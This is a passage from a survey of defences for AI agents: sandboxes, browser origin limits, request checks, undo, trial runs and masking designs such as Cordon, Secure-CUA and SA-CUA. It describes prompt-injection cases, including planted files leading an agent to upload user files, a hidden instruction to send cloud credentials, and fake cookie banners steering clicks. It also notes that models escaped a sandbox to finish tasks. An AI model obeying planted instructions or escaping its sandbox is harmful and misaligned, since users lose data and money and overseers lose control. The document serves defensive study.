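Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data rather than approve an action. For example, an email might contain a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a risky action. The user has to approve all ten actions if the planner reads the email as untrusted, but endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one.

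That one question is riskier than any of the ten. A user who approves a forged list approves everything on it, and no later prompt gives them a chance to notice the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the agents asked and assumed that people would answer correctly, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often failed to do so. People may pay more attention when an agent asks less often, but neither study tested that.

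Labels can at least make the agent's question to the user more useful. Suppose the address book has an account number for Hartley, and the September email gives a different one. The firm may have changed banks, or a thief may have written the email. The agent can ask, "Pay £480.00 to a new account? The number comes from an email and doesn't match your address book." The user can then ring Hartley on the phone number they already have.

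Label checks can't fully replace the user's approval. Kolluri and colleagues note that labels protect against attacks but not against the model's own errors. For example, the agent might misunderstand the request and send Hartley a deposit for work the user never ordered. The payee comes from the address book and the amount from the planner, which the system trusts, so the payment passes the label check and the agent sends it without asking the user.

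## Keeping the agent from acting outside the checked program

A check on the Hartley program protects the user's money only if the agent can't pay in any other way, such as through an unrestricted shell or network connection. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that every action that has an effect must pass through the checker. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles for secure systems. In 1972, James Anderson had described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering, and is small enough to test thoroughly. Tether follows this model. Sistla and colleagues list the components its users must trust, including the operating system's kernel, the software that traces each command, the disposable file layer and the network proxy. An error in any of these could let an action through unchecked.

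### What a checker can see at each layer

Even if every action passes through a checker, the checker may not receive enough information to judge it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state this formally. Write *H* for everything an agent has done and π(*H*) for the part of it that the checker observes. Suppose *H* breaks the rules and another history, *H*′, obeys them. If

π(*H*) = π(*H*′),

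the checker has no reliable way to stop one and allow the other. For example, a filter that observes only which servers the agent contacts can't distinguish a £480 payment to Hartley from a £480 payment to a thief, since both are connections to the bank.

Developers can place a checker at several layers, and the same payment looks different at each:

| Layer | What the checker observes | What it misses |
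|---|---|---|
| Programming language | A call to `pay`, with the origin of each value | Anything done by programs outside the language |
| Tool interface | `pay("Hartley Plumbing", 480)` | Where the 480 came from, unless something tracks it |
| Operating system | A process opening an encrypted connection to the bank | The payee and the amount |
| Browser, by website | The agent clicking on the bank's site | What each click does |
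| Browser, by request | A request to the bank's payment address, usually with its details | Whether the user owes the money |

A checker in the operating system is harder to bypass than one in the language, because every ordinary program has to go through the operating system to use files and network connections. But it has much less information about what each action is for.

Zhou and colleagues, who built Elba, regard operating-system sandboxes and Elba's file-access tokens as complementary. A sandbox usually confines a process to a fixed set of folders. Elba's programs can narrow their tokens as they run, and a developer could extend the tokens to cover things the operating system doesn't recognise, such as all the files on one branch of a software project.

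### Operating-system sandboxes

Coding agents now commonly run their commands in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, which lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free use of the network could send out any secret file it can read, and an agent that can change any file could weaken the sandbox itself.

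The method of sandboxing an agent depends on the operating system. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how the company, which makes a code editor, does it on three systems. On macOS, Cursor uses Seatbelt, an old Apple tool that applies a list of permissions to a command and everything it starts. On Linux, it combines two kernel features, one that restricts access to files and one that blocks dangerous requests to the kernel. On Windows, it runs the Linux version inside a Linux subsystem, because most of Windows' own sandboxing tools suit browsers better than general programming tools.

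Virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer, start slowly and use a lot of memory, but Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that developers can often judge a shell command when the agent asks permission, but most office workers can't, so the boundary has to work without relying on their judgment. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

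A sandbox can allow or block the bank's website, but it can't check whether a payment is the right one. Anthropic learned of a similar weakness in Cowork from an outside report. A planted file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox's rules permitted the upload because Cowork can't work without access to that service.

Anthropic now says that approving a website gives the agent every function the site offers. It fixed the problem by adding a proxy that reads requests to its service and passes only those carrying the session's own credential. This in effect moved the check to a layer where the two accounts can be told apart.

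Restricting file access by location has the same weakness. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent may work. A sandbox that checks only the location allows every deletion. A rule on how many files one task may delete would stop the command, but someone has to write that rule and choose the limit.

### Rules that match the text of commands

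Many coding agents also compare each shell command with lists of permitted and forbidden text. These rules are weak because the text of a command often doesn't determine what the command does. Its effects can depend on the contents of a script it runs, or on a variable whose value may not exist until the command runs. There are also many ways to write a command with the same effect, and whoever writes a list has to foresee all of them.

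In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent investigates a fault in a shop's checkout. It reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command changes a file that controls remote access to the machine, but nothing in the request shows this.

Zhou and colleagues add that commands are the wrong thing to ask users about. A user may want to let the agent change anything in one folder, but instead gets a request to approve several lines of shell code. If the software that reads the command makes a mistake, as Claude Code's did in March 2026, the list can stop working without anyone noticing. Such lists can still catch an agent's accidental mistakes, but they give little protection against an agent that an attacker controls.

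Tether avoids reading the text, but some uncertainty remains because its record of a command's effects shows which files a program read and wrote, not what the program did with the data in between. As a precaution, Tether treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data from the first to the second, even if the files are unrelated. Sistla and colleagues tested these inferences by generating chains of file operations, carrying out each chain with a random mix of commands, and comparing Tether's result with the correct one.

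### Limiting which websites the agent can use

A browser normally stops code from one origin, which is roughly a site's address, from reading the user's data on another. An agent that reads and clicks in every tab can undo this separation, since it could copy a message from the user's email into a form on a stranger's site.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that Google Chrome keeps for each task: one that the agent may only read, and one where it may also click and type. If the user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be in the first set and the grocer in the second. Chrome doesn't show the model embedded content, such as an advertisement, from any other origin. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore send data only to sites where the agent is already allowed to act.

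The agent's planner can't add an origin by itself. Before the agent visits a new origin, a separate component uses a language model to decide whether the origin is relevant to the task. This component never reads the content of web pages, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome can enforce the resulting limits strictly, but they are only as good as the model's judgement of relevance. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act.

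Once the bank is one of those origins, the limit doesn't distinguish between payments. Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits a banking site, based on a fixed list of sensitive sites. It tries to pause before a purchase or payment too, but it must first detect that the agent is about to make one.

### Checking the requests behind the clicks

Clicks on a website matter mainly because they cause the browser to send requests to the site's server. A click at (812, 440) has no fixed meaning, but the request that follows it often does. For example, one request to the code-hosting site GitLab always adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or keystroke triggered it.

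*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this to apply rules to agents that browse by clicking. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives a name such as `PlaceOrder` to each request that matters for security. They or another trusted party also write a set of policies, such as one that allows `PlaceOrder` only up to a certain amount. When the user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for at most $50, a language model chooses the policies and sets the limit to $50. It uses only the user's instruction and the list of policies, and reads no web pages. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then checks every request the agent's session sends.

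The check sometimes needs information that isn't in the request. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so ceLLMate reads it from the checkout page, and it has to make sure the page has finished updating. ceLLMate can also count orders, so that a $50 limit doesn't allow two $49 orders.

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on GitLab with tasks such as commenting on a reported fault. They wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks directly, as if the attacker had complete control, rather than relying on planted text to fool the agent. The attacks included deleting projects and stealing access credentials. ceLLMate blocked all 12, and the test pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

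All 12 attacks needed a request that the policy forbade. If the policy allows comments, ceLLMate doesn't judge what a comment says, so its 12 successes don't show whether it would stop an attack carried out through the text of a comment.

Choosing the policies was less reliable than enforcing them. Three models chose the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. On shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart. A user who noticed this error could correct it before the agent started.

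The approach also needs websites to cooperate. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations, and a wrong or incomplete sitemap may leave the user no safer than having none. ceLLMate also doesn't check the different kind of connection that some websites use to send live updates, often in a private format. Desktop software is even harder to check because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, clicks in desktop applications and system dialogs don't go through a common protocol where a checker could intercept them.

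### Undoing an action instead of checking it first

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. It proposes letting the agent act, showing the user what happened, and offering an undo button. Where an action can't be undone, it proposes limiting the possible damage in advance, mainly by withholding credentials. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but not give it access to their bank account.

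The GoEX system undoes different actions in different ways. For a database, it can leave a change provisional until the user accepts it. For files, it can keep earlier versions with Git. For online services, it looks up an action that reverses the original or asks a language model to suggest one, then records whether the suggestion worked. A suggested reversal may fail the first time it is tried, so developers who need a guarantee can supply a list of actions paired with tested reversals.

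How much an undo can restore varies a great deal:

| Action | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|
| Editing a file | Yes, if it kept the old version |
| Changing a database record | Yes, while the change is still provisional |
| Deleting an email | Only if it saved a copy first |
| Posting in a team chat | It can delete the post, but people may have read it |
| Paying Hartley | No, though Hartley or the bank may return the money |
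| Emailing a password to a stranger | No, though the user can change the password |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions similarly, from those that change nothing outside the agent, through those that can be undone exactly, to those for which any remedy is impossible or too expensive. A developer can always restore the agent's own memory to an earlier point, but that won't bring back the money or make the stranger forget the password.

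Research on undoing agents' work is still thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment, were the rarest. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that try to recover whole workflows. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions, and an "undo agent" works backward through it. According to *POLAR*, neither system shows beforehand how it would recover, so people can examine the recovery only after it has happened.

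Undoing an action also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. If the agent enters a wrong price in a shop's database on Monday and the owner finds it on Friday, the owner can easily restore the old price, but customers have already paid the wrong one. Patil and colleagues accept that checking first is sometimes better. They would rather judge a cake by tasting it than by inspecting its recipe, but for a financial audit they might want to check the process.

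### Trial runs and delayed effects

A trial run combines some advantages of both approaches, because the checker can examine real results before they become permanent. Tether does this for one command at a time. Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, does it for a whole task. The agent edits a temporary copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the files, the messages and the data behind them together. It then either makes the changes and sends the messages or discards everything.

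Like FORGE, Cordon tracks what each message depends on. If an agent summarises a log that contains a password and then writes to colleagues about the fault, Cordon can hold the message back even if a filter wouldn't recognise the password in it.

In a test of 45 risky workflows, an ordinary agent completed the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before any harm occurred, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so this result shows that the design works as intended but doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. Cordon also reversed the local changes from five failed runs in a median of about four milliseconds.

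An outbox only delays an effect, and Cordon can't take back a message after sending it. Delay also doesn't suit every task. An agent that needs a quote from Hartley before it can continue has to send its request before the task is finished. If the system crashes while sending something, Cordon does guard against duplicates by not sending it again without evidence that the first attempt failed. This could have prevented the double bank transfer in *OS-Omni*.

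For services that nobody can copy, such as a bank, Patil and colleagues suggest that the operator offer a dry run, which reports what a request would do without doing it. Some cloud services already have this feature. A dry run of `pay` could reveal the £3 fee for urgent payments that was missing from the tool's description, in time for the user to decline.

An action program makes it easier to combine these methods. Its text shows which operations it can call, so the surrounding software can run the reversible operations on a copy and reserve the strictest check for `pay`. With a GUI agent, the software would first have to work out which clicks it can undo.

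### What sandboxes have changed in practice

The best-measured benefit of sandboxes is that agents interrupt people less. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported systems now run in the sandbox. The 84% and 40% figures measure different things in different products, so they can't be used to rank the two sandboxes.

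Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it attributes part of this to approval fatigue. It hasn't reported whether sandbox users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Neither company has published a comparison of how often agents caused harm with and without a sandbox, and the evidence on incidents consists mostly of individual cases. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing obvious marked it as suspect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would reliably stop such an attack.

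Other cases involved faults in the boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. It has found that long-established sandboxing tools held up well and that the parts it wrote itself were more likely to fail. Developers of a new checker for action programs should probably expect their own code to be more likely to fail too.

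### Keeping the credentials with the checker

One way to make a checker hard to avoid is to give it something the agent needs and can't get elsewhere. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real credential for GitHub, where many programmers store their code. It sends its changes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which runs checks such as whether they are going to the permitted branch. The proxy adds the real credential and sends the changes on to GitHub only if they pass.

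The Hartley program could work the same way. If only the software behind `pay` has the bank login, other code the agent writes may reach the bank's server but can't log in to move money. The sandbox then has less to do, though it still has to protect the login and the user's files.

This separation is much harder when the agent works in the user's own browser. If the user is already logged in to their bank, for example, any click the agent makes on the bank's site has the user's full permissions, and the checker has no credential to withhold from the agent.

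## Adding checkable programs to agents that use the screen

If Hartley's customer has a bank with only a website, the agent has to pay by clicking, probably in a browser that is already logged in. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes the interface through which an agent acts from the way it selects its next action. Most GUI agents choose one action at a time after looking at the latest screen, but clicking doesn't require this, and many tool-calling agents also choose one action at a time. An agent could instead write rules or a program that a machine can check, and then carry them out with the mouse.

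### Rules for the task, and apps that declare what a tap does

VeriSafe Agent, which Lee and colleagues built for Android phones in 2025, leaves the GUI agent as it is and checks its taps against rules for the task. In their main example, a user wants to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm, and wants the agent to do nothing if there is no table. A language model turns this request into three rules, slightly simplified here:

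```
R1: name = "R" and date = today and time < 19:00
    and available = true               ->  Reserve
R2: Reserve and success = true         ->  Done
R3: name = "R" and date = today and time < 19:00
    and available is not true          ->  Done
```

The first rule gives the conditions for making the reservation. The other two define when the task is finished, either because the reservation went through or because there was no table. Every variable starts as undefined, and any condition on an undefined variable counts as false, so the agent can't finish under the third rule without checking whether a table is available.

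To connect these variables to the screen, the app's developer adds a few lines of code for each button that matters. Those lines run before the button's ordinary code and report how a tap would change the variables. Suppose the agent finds restaurant R, selects 8 pm by mistake and is about to tap "Reserve". The app reports a time of 20:00, the first rule fails, and VeriSafe Agent blocks the tap. The agent receives a message listing the unmet condition and can go back to change the time.

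This avoids the forward assessment problem, the difficulty of predicting what a tap will do, because the button's developer can state what it does. For example, a shop's developer can declare that the "Continue" button charges the card. When the result depends on a server, such as whether the restaurant accepts the booking, the app can report it only after the tap.

The declarations have to be complete, though. In one of Lee and colleagues' code samples, a declaration takes the restaurant's name from the search box. If that were the only declaration, the agent could search for the requested restaurant, open a different one from the results, and still satisfy the condition on the name.

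Some failed conditions are harmless. An agent that needs three apples may have to tap a plus sign three times, and the count is wrong after the first tap. VeriSafe Agent treats such a mismatch as a warning and allows the tap if the agent repeats it. It enforces a rule strictly only when the agent marks a tap as critical, meaning it should achieve one of the goals in the rules. The safeguard therefore depends on the agent it is supposed to check. An agent that mistakes "Reserve" for a way to see more times wouldn't mark that tap as critical. The developer, who already declares what the button does, seems better placed to mark it.

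VeriSafe Agent also treats two strings as equal if their similarity in meaning scores above 0.7, so "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This is sensible for dates but risky for payees, because a forger's "Hartley Plumbing Services" might well match "Hartley Plumbing".

Ordinary code checks that the translated rules are well formed and use the right types. One language model then translates the rules back into English, and another compares the result with the request. This can catch a missing condition but could miss an ambiguous word, as can happen when a model restates a database query.

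VeriSafe Agent correctly judged between 94.3% and 98.33% of the runs on the 300 instructions mentioned earlier, which cover 18 apps. The most accurate version raised 4 false alarms on 150 correct runs and missed 1 of 150 mismatched runs. It already had a list of the conditions relevant to each instruction, so accuracy on unfamiliar requests would probably be closer to 94.3%.

The messages also helped the agent complete tasks. Working alone, it completed 10 of 25 long tasks. With VeriSafe Agent, it also completed 9 of the 15 it had failed, or 13 with the list of conditions. With feedback from a language-model reviewer instead, it completed none of those 15.

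Lee and colleagues created the mismatched runs by changing details in the instructions, such as replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books". The results therefore measure how well the system detects mistakes, and attacks might be harder to catch. No app developer took part, and the researchers didn't have the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand with what each tap would change. They estimate that a developer would need to add about ten lines of code per app to declare these changes. That is little work, but someone at each company would have to write the lines and update them whenever the app changes, and the checker can't detect a wrong declaration.

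### Writing the whole plan before seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use the screen, without needing help from developers. CaMeL's planner writes a single program before reading any data. In the adapted version, the planner never sees the screen, and the program queries a quarantined model about what is on it.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) finds that every task in WebArena is compatible with a program fixed in advance, and that 81% need no language model while the program runs. But this approach requires each site to offer typed functions with known effects. A planner that has only the screen to work with must guess what it might look like at every point, including whether the browser is open, which page it shows, and whether a cookie notice covers the page.

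Foerster and colleagues therefore instruct the planner to write steps in a fixed pattern: observe the screen, test a guess about it, then act. In simplified form, part of a plan might be:

```
seen = summarize_screenshot("What is covering the page?")
if verify_hypothesis(seen, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    button = find("the button that rejects optional cookies")
    click(button)
```

The actual plans also try other descriptions if `find` fails and check whether each click changed the screen. All these alternatives make the plans long:

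| Type of plan | Lines of code | Function calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| For typed tools, on AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| For screens, without the fixed pattern | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| For screens, with the fixed pattern | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a plan for using the screen are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. The plan exists before the agent acts, so a user could read and approve it, as Foerster and colleagues point out. But one plan for changing a font has 213 lines and 40 branches, and few users would read all of that before approving it. A machine could read the plan, and `find("the button that rejects optional cookies")` is more informative than a pair of coordinates. To apply a policy, the machine would still need information about what each click does, a problem Foerster and colleagues leave to future work.

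#### What the OSWorld results mean

The longer plans, which had the fixed pattern, solved 58.3% of 60 OSWorld tasks within three attempts, compared with 18.3% for plans without the pattern.

Most of the main results use pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection in at most 15 steps. With whole plans, the agent solved 56.9% of these tasks within five attempts but only 28.4% on the first.

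They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but this compares three attempts with whole plans to one attempt without them. On its first attempt at the 339 tasks that a script could score, the agent solved 51 with whole plans and 60 without them.

Extra attempts do little harm when the task is to change a font, but a second attempt to pay a bill might pay it again, and somebody has to work out which attempt succeeded. The first-attempt figures are the right ones to use for actions that can't be undone.

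Some tasks are hard to plan without seeing the screen. One is to browse the natural products database on a drug-information website. The link is several pages deep, under a heading for drug categories, and the planner tended to leave the site and look for a different database. Better planners help. Of the nine models Foerster and colleagues tried on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, solving 12.

Planning one step at a time, as Fides does, solved 66.7% of the 60 tasks within five attempts, about the same as whole plans. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for whole plans.

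#### The right plan with the wrong branch or target

The program limits which actions are possible, but the quarantined model's answers determine which of them run. Foerster and colleagues call attacks on those answers branch steering. For example, an advertiser could make a banner look like a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicks the banner and arrives at the advertiser's site. The agent has followed the plan exactly, and a user who read the plan beforehand would have no reason to object to that step.

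Foerster and colleagues tested two defences. One compared the model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other used a second model to check that answer. They found attacks that got past both, and making the checks stricter caused more false alarms on harmless tasks.

The agent can also take the correct branch and click the wrong thing. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole-plan agent on a forum where the user wanted to upvote a particular post. Misleading text elsewhere on the page caused `find` to return the position of another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it in four of five runs. The program still contained the words "upvote button", and a check would have passed it because the check must rely on `find` returning the right position.

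### Hiding what strangers wrote

Both kinds of failure begin when a model looks at content that an attacker can write. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide that content from the main agent by covering untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders labelled, for example, "review" or "advertisement". The agent can still see the site's own menus and buttons, so it can work step by step as usual. If it needs something from a hidden review, it asks a quarantined model, which may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed list. If the agent needs free text, the user has to approve it.

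On 100 tasks across ten websites built for the test, masking left success rates about the same and made tasks 5% to 84% more expensive, depending on the model and the kind of task. Nikolić and colleagues want site owners to label the untrusted regions, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

They also had a language model write the rules from each page's structure, with the text removed so it couldn't mislead the model. The model found every type of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about one in ten on GitLab. The same method did much worse in Seip and colleagues' test, which used a different model and a broader definition of untrusted content.

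*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) also limits which controls the agent can use. A model classifies each button as required for the task or not. Its input is limited to the task, the button and the page elements that enclose it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the result. In the main tests, this reduced attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. But if the task requires reading reviews, a malicious one could still steer the agent towards the wrong button among those it is allowed to use.

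Masking alone leaves a similar gap. If the quarantined model labels an issue as critical, the main agent can choose what to do about it. An attacker who can change that label may be able to make the agent act on the wrong issue.

### One small program for each step

Secure-CUA combines masking with a program for each action. The agent sees the masked screen, then writes a short program that sets which questions it will ask about the hidden content and how it will use the answers.

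In Choudhary and colleagues' example, Bob manages an online shop and asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page contains the review, an advertisement, and a form with Title and Description fields. The review might include an instruction to paste it into Title, and the advertisement might mislead the model that locates the field. Secure-CUA handles the request as follows:

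1. A browser extension covers the review and the advertisement with numbered boxes. A label on each box gives the kind of element and the approximate length of its text.
2. The planner reads Bob's request, looks at the masked screen and writes a program. If the review is in box 7, a simple version is:

```
review = query(7, "Return the exact review text.", str)
emit(Type("Description Field", review))
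```

3. The surrounding software checks that the program follows the language's rules. A program can contain conditions and short loops, but it can't import code or open files, and it may make at most 32 queries. It must write out the description of its target, so text from the page can never become a target.
4. A quarantined model sees box 7 uncovered and returns the review. The program receives only a reference to the text and can pass it on without revealing it to the planner.
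5. Another model finds the Description field on the masked screen. It sees neither the review nor the advertisement.
6. The software confirms that the chosen point is in an editable field and that the page hasn't changed. It then inserts the review and masks the field, so that the planner doesn't read the text on its next step.

If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field, those words end up in Description with the rest of the review.

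Choudhary and colleagues state the first requirement as an equation. Write *T* for the trusted part of the screen and *U* for the untrusted part. The program fixes the queries, *q*, and the way it uses their answers, *g*, before any model reads *U*. The action is then

*a* = *g*(*T*, *q*(*U*)).

An attacker who controls *U* can change the answers, but not the questions or how the program uses the answers. The second requirement is that the click lands on the intended target whatever *U* contains. Choudhary and colleagues prove by induction that if both requirements hold at every step, they hold for a run of any length. The proof assumes that the masks cover everything an attacker can write, and that the model in step 5 finds the right control on the masked screen.

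The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answers are true. If a forged Hartley email contains a thief's account number, the program will type that number into the correct field.

The program also doesn't show what a button does. `Click("the Continue button")` prevents an advertisement from diverting the click, but pressing Continue could still charge the card. Choudhary and colleagues note that a policy could check each program before the program makes any queries. The policy would then have a description of the button, which is better than coordinates but may still not be enough.

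#### Performance without attacks

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each task five times with each model, for a total of 6,000 runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | about 141 s |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 s |
| Whole-task plan | 13.17% | 408 s |

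The average difference between the first two is small, but some individual gains and losses are larger. On the shop's administration pages, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 20.4 percentage points better with Secure-CUA. The largest loss was 13.4 points, with Claude Opus 5. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that splitting the work among several models may help on crowded pages, because the planner has less to keep track of.

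The whole-plan agent used the older GPT-5 as its planner and had only one plan per run. A newer planner might do better, but the gap is very large. Writing a new program after each screen seems to help much more than having the whole plan in advance.

The ability to handle free text also mattered. About half (47.6%) of Secure-CUA's queries were for text, which the agent often needed to copy into a form or return to the user. Nikolić and colleagues' system would have needed the user's approval for each of these queries.

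The evaluation included no attacks, so the evidence for Secure-CUA's security is the proof, which depends on the masks. People wrote the masking rules by hand, with 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages. If they left out an entry, the planner could read text from an attacker and the guarantee would no longer apply. Choudhary and colleagues tested only websites, and a desktop version would need another way to find and cover untrusted regions.

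### Confirming values from a trusted source

Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, deals with both the missing masks and the false values. It starts with the contents of every window hidden and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted, so a missing rule leaves trusted content hidden rather than exposing untrusted content. A language model writes the rules once for each application or type of page, from a description of its structure that leaves out the text. SA-CUA uses the accessibility tree, so it also works with desktop applications.

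On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, the rules exposed no untrusted free text. But the rules written by GPT-5.6 Luna also hid 61.8% of the trusted items, and those written by Qwen3.8-27B hid 76.8%.

SA-CUA has an optional exception that reveals any item matching one of 24 patterns, such as a price, date or rating, because such an item is too short to contain an instruction. With this exception on, about 60% of the short untrusted values stayed visible. However, Seip and colleagues themselves argue, in criticizing other systems, that a single yes-or-no answer can be enough to steer an agent. A price can also be enough if the user has told the agent to buy only below a certain amount.

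#### How a value becomes trusted

The planner can't read a hidden value or use it in an action with consequences until SA-CUA has confirmed it. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called `termcolor`. A component that hasn't seen the post works out the expected answer from trusted sources, such as the user's request or what the planner already knows. Ordinary code then compares that answer with the post's recommendation. The post's author can make the comparison fail, but can't get it to accept a different package by writing something persuasive.

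For the Hartley payment, SA-CUA could compare the account number in the email with one the user had saved. This would block a payment to a thief's account. If Hartley were a new supplier, there would be no saved number, so the agent couldn't make the payment.

Some requests are too vague for this to work. If the user tells the agent to follow the instructions on the screen, there is no trusted source for what those instructions should be. A language model checks requests before the agent starts and returns the ones that are too vague to the user for more detail.

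#### Results with and without attacks

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with the whole-plan design. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with one run per task:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded on the unprotected agent | Completed: unprotected | Completed: whole plan | Completed: SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 where the agent can ignore the attacker's text | 7.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
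| 65 where the attack poses as a necessary step | 38.5% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| 78 where the attack replaces a value | 38.5% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| 36 from OSWorld, without attacks | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 on ten small websites, without attacks | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or the whole-plan agent. SA-CUA completed far more tasks than the whole-plan agent, but on the small websites it completed only about half as many as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks require acting on information that no other source can confirm. For example, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop meets the user's requirement.

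SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent on successful tasks, even when it could reuse stored parts of its long instructions. Secure-CUA needed only about 10% more tokens, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

The zeros in the attack tests are encouraging, but Seip and colleagues designed the methods for confirming values around the kinds of task in those tests. Users will have other tasks, and some will need values that none of these methods can confirm. SA-CUA also accepts GitHub as a reference because some software has no other authoritative source, but anyone can publish there. SA-CUA doesn't protect secrets either, so the agent could still put confidential information in a public post.

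The best models already resist many of these attacks without any such system. Seip and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use service, with its normal safeguards, on ten tasks they considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from a sender impersonating a colleague, and sent the impersonator a sales report. When little is at stake, a user of Opus 5 might reasonably accept the remaining risk to keep the tasks that the added system would prevent the agent from completing. Ten tests don't provide much reassurance if the agent has access to a bank account.

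### What a reviewer could check beforehand

The four main designs give a reviewer different things to read, and they depend on different assumptions:

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What a reviewer could read beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSafe Agent (Lee and colleagues) | A tap marked as critical runs only if the rules for the task allow it | The rules match the request, apps declare effects correctly, and the agent marks critical taps | A few rules for the whole task |
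| Whole plans (Foerster and colleagues) | Text on the screen can't add an action | A model reads the screen and finds buttons correctly | Every possible action, in a long program |
| Secure-CUA (Choudhary and colleagues) | Untrusted content affects an action only as its program allows | Masks cover all untrusted content, and a model finds the right button on the masked screen | A short program for the next action |
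| SA-CUA (Seip and colleagues) | Hidden values affect important actions only after confirmation | Revealed content and reference sources are trustworthy | The lists of trusted sites and contacts, but no plan |

VeriSafe Agent's rules are the closest to the original Hartley program. A rule for a banking app could require the payee to be Hartley and the amount to be below £500, and a user could read it in a few seconds. VeriSafe Agent is also the only one of the four designs in which someone has stated what pressing a button will do.

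The other three mainly control who can influence a click. This helps against attackers, but not much when the agent makes its own mistake. Suppose the bank's website lists two bills from Hartley in a trusted part of the page, and the agent chooses the August bill instead of the September one. Whole plans, Secure-CUA and SA-CUA could all let it pay the wrong bill. VeriSafe Agent could stop the payment if the rules include the month and the app reports it.

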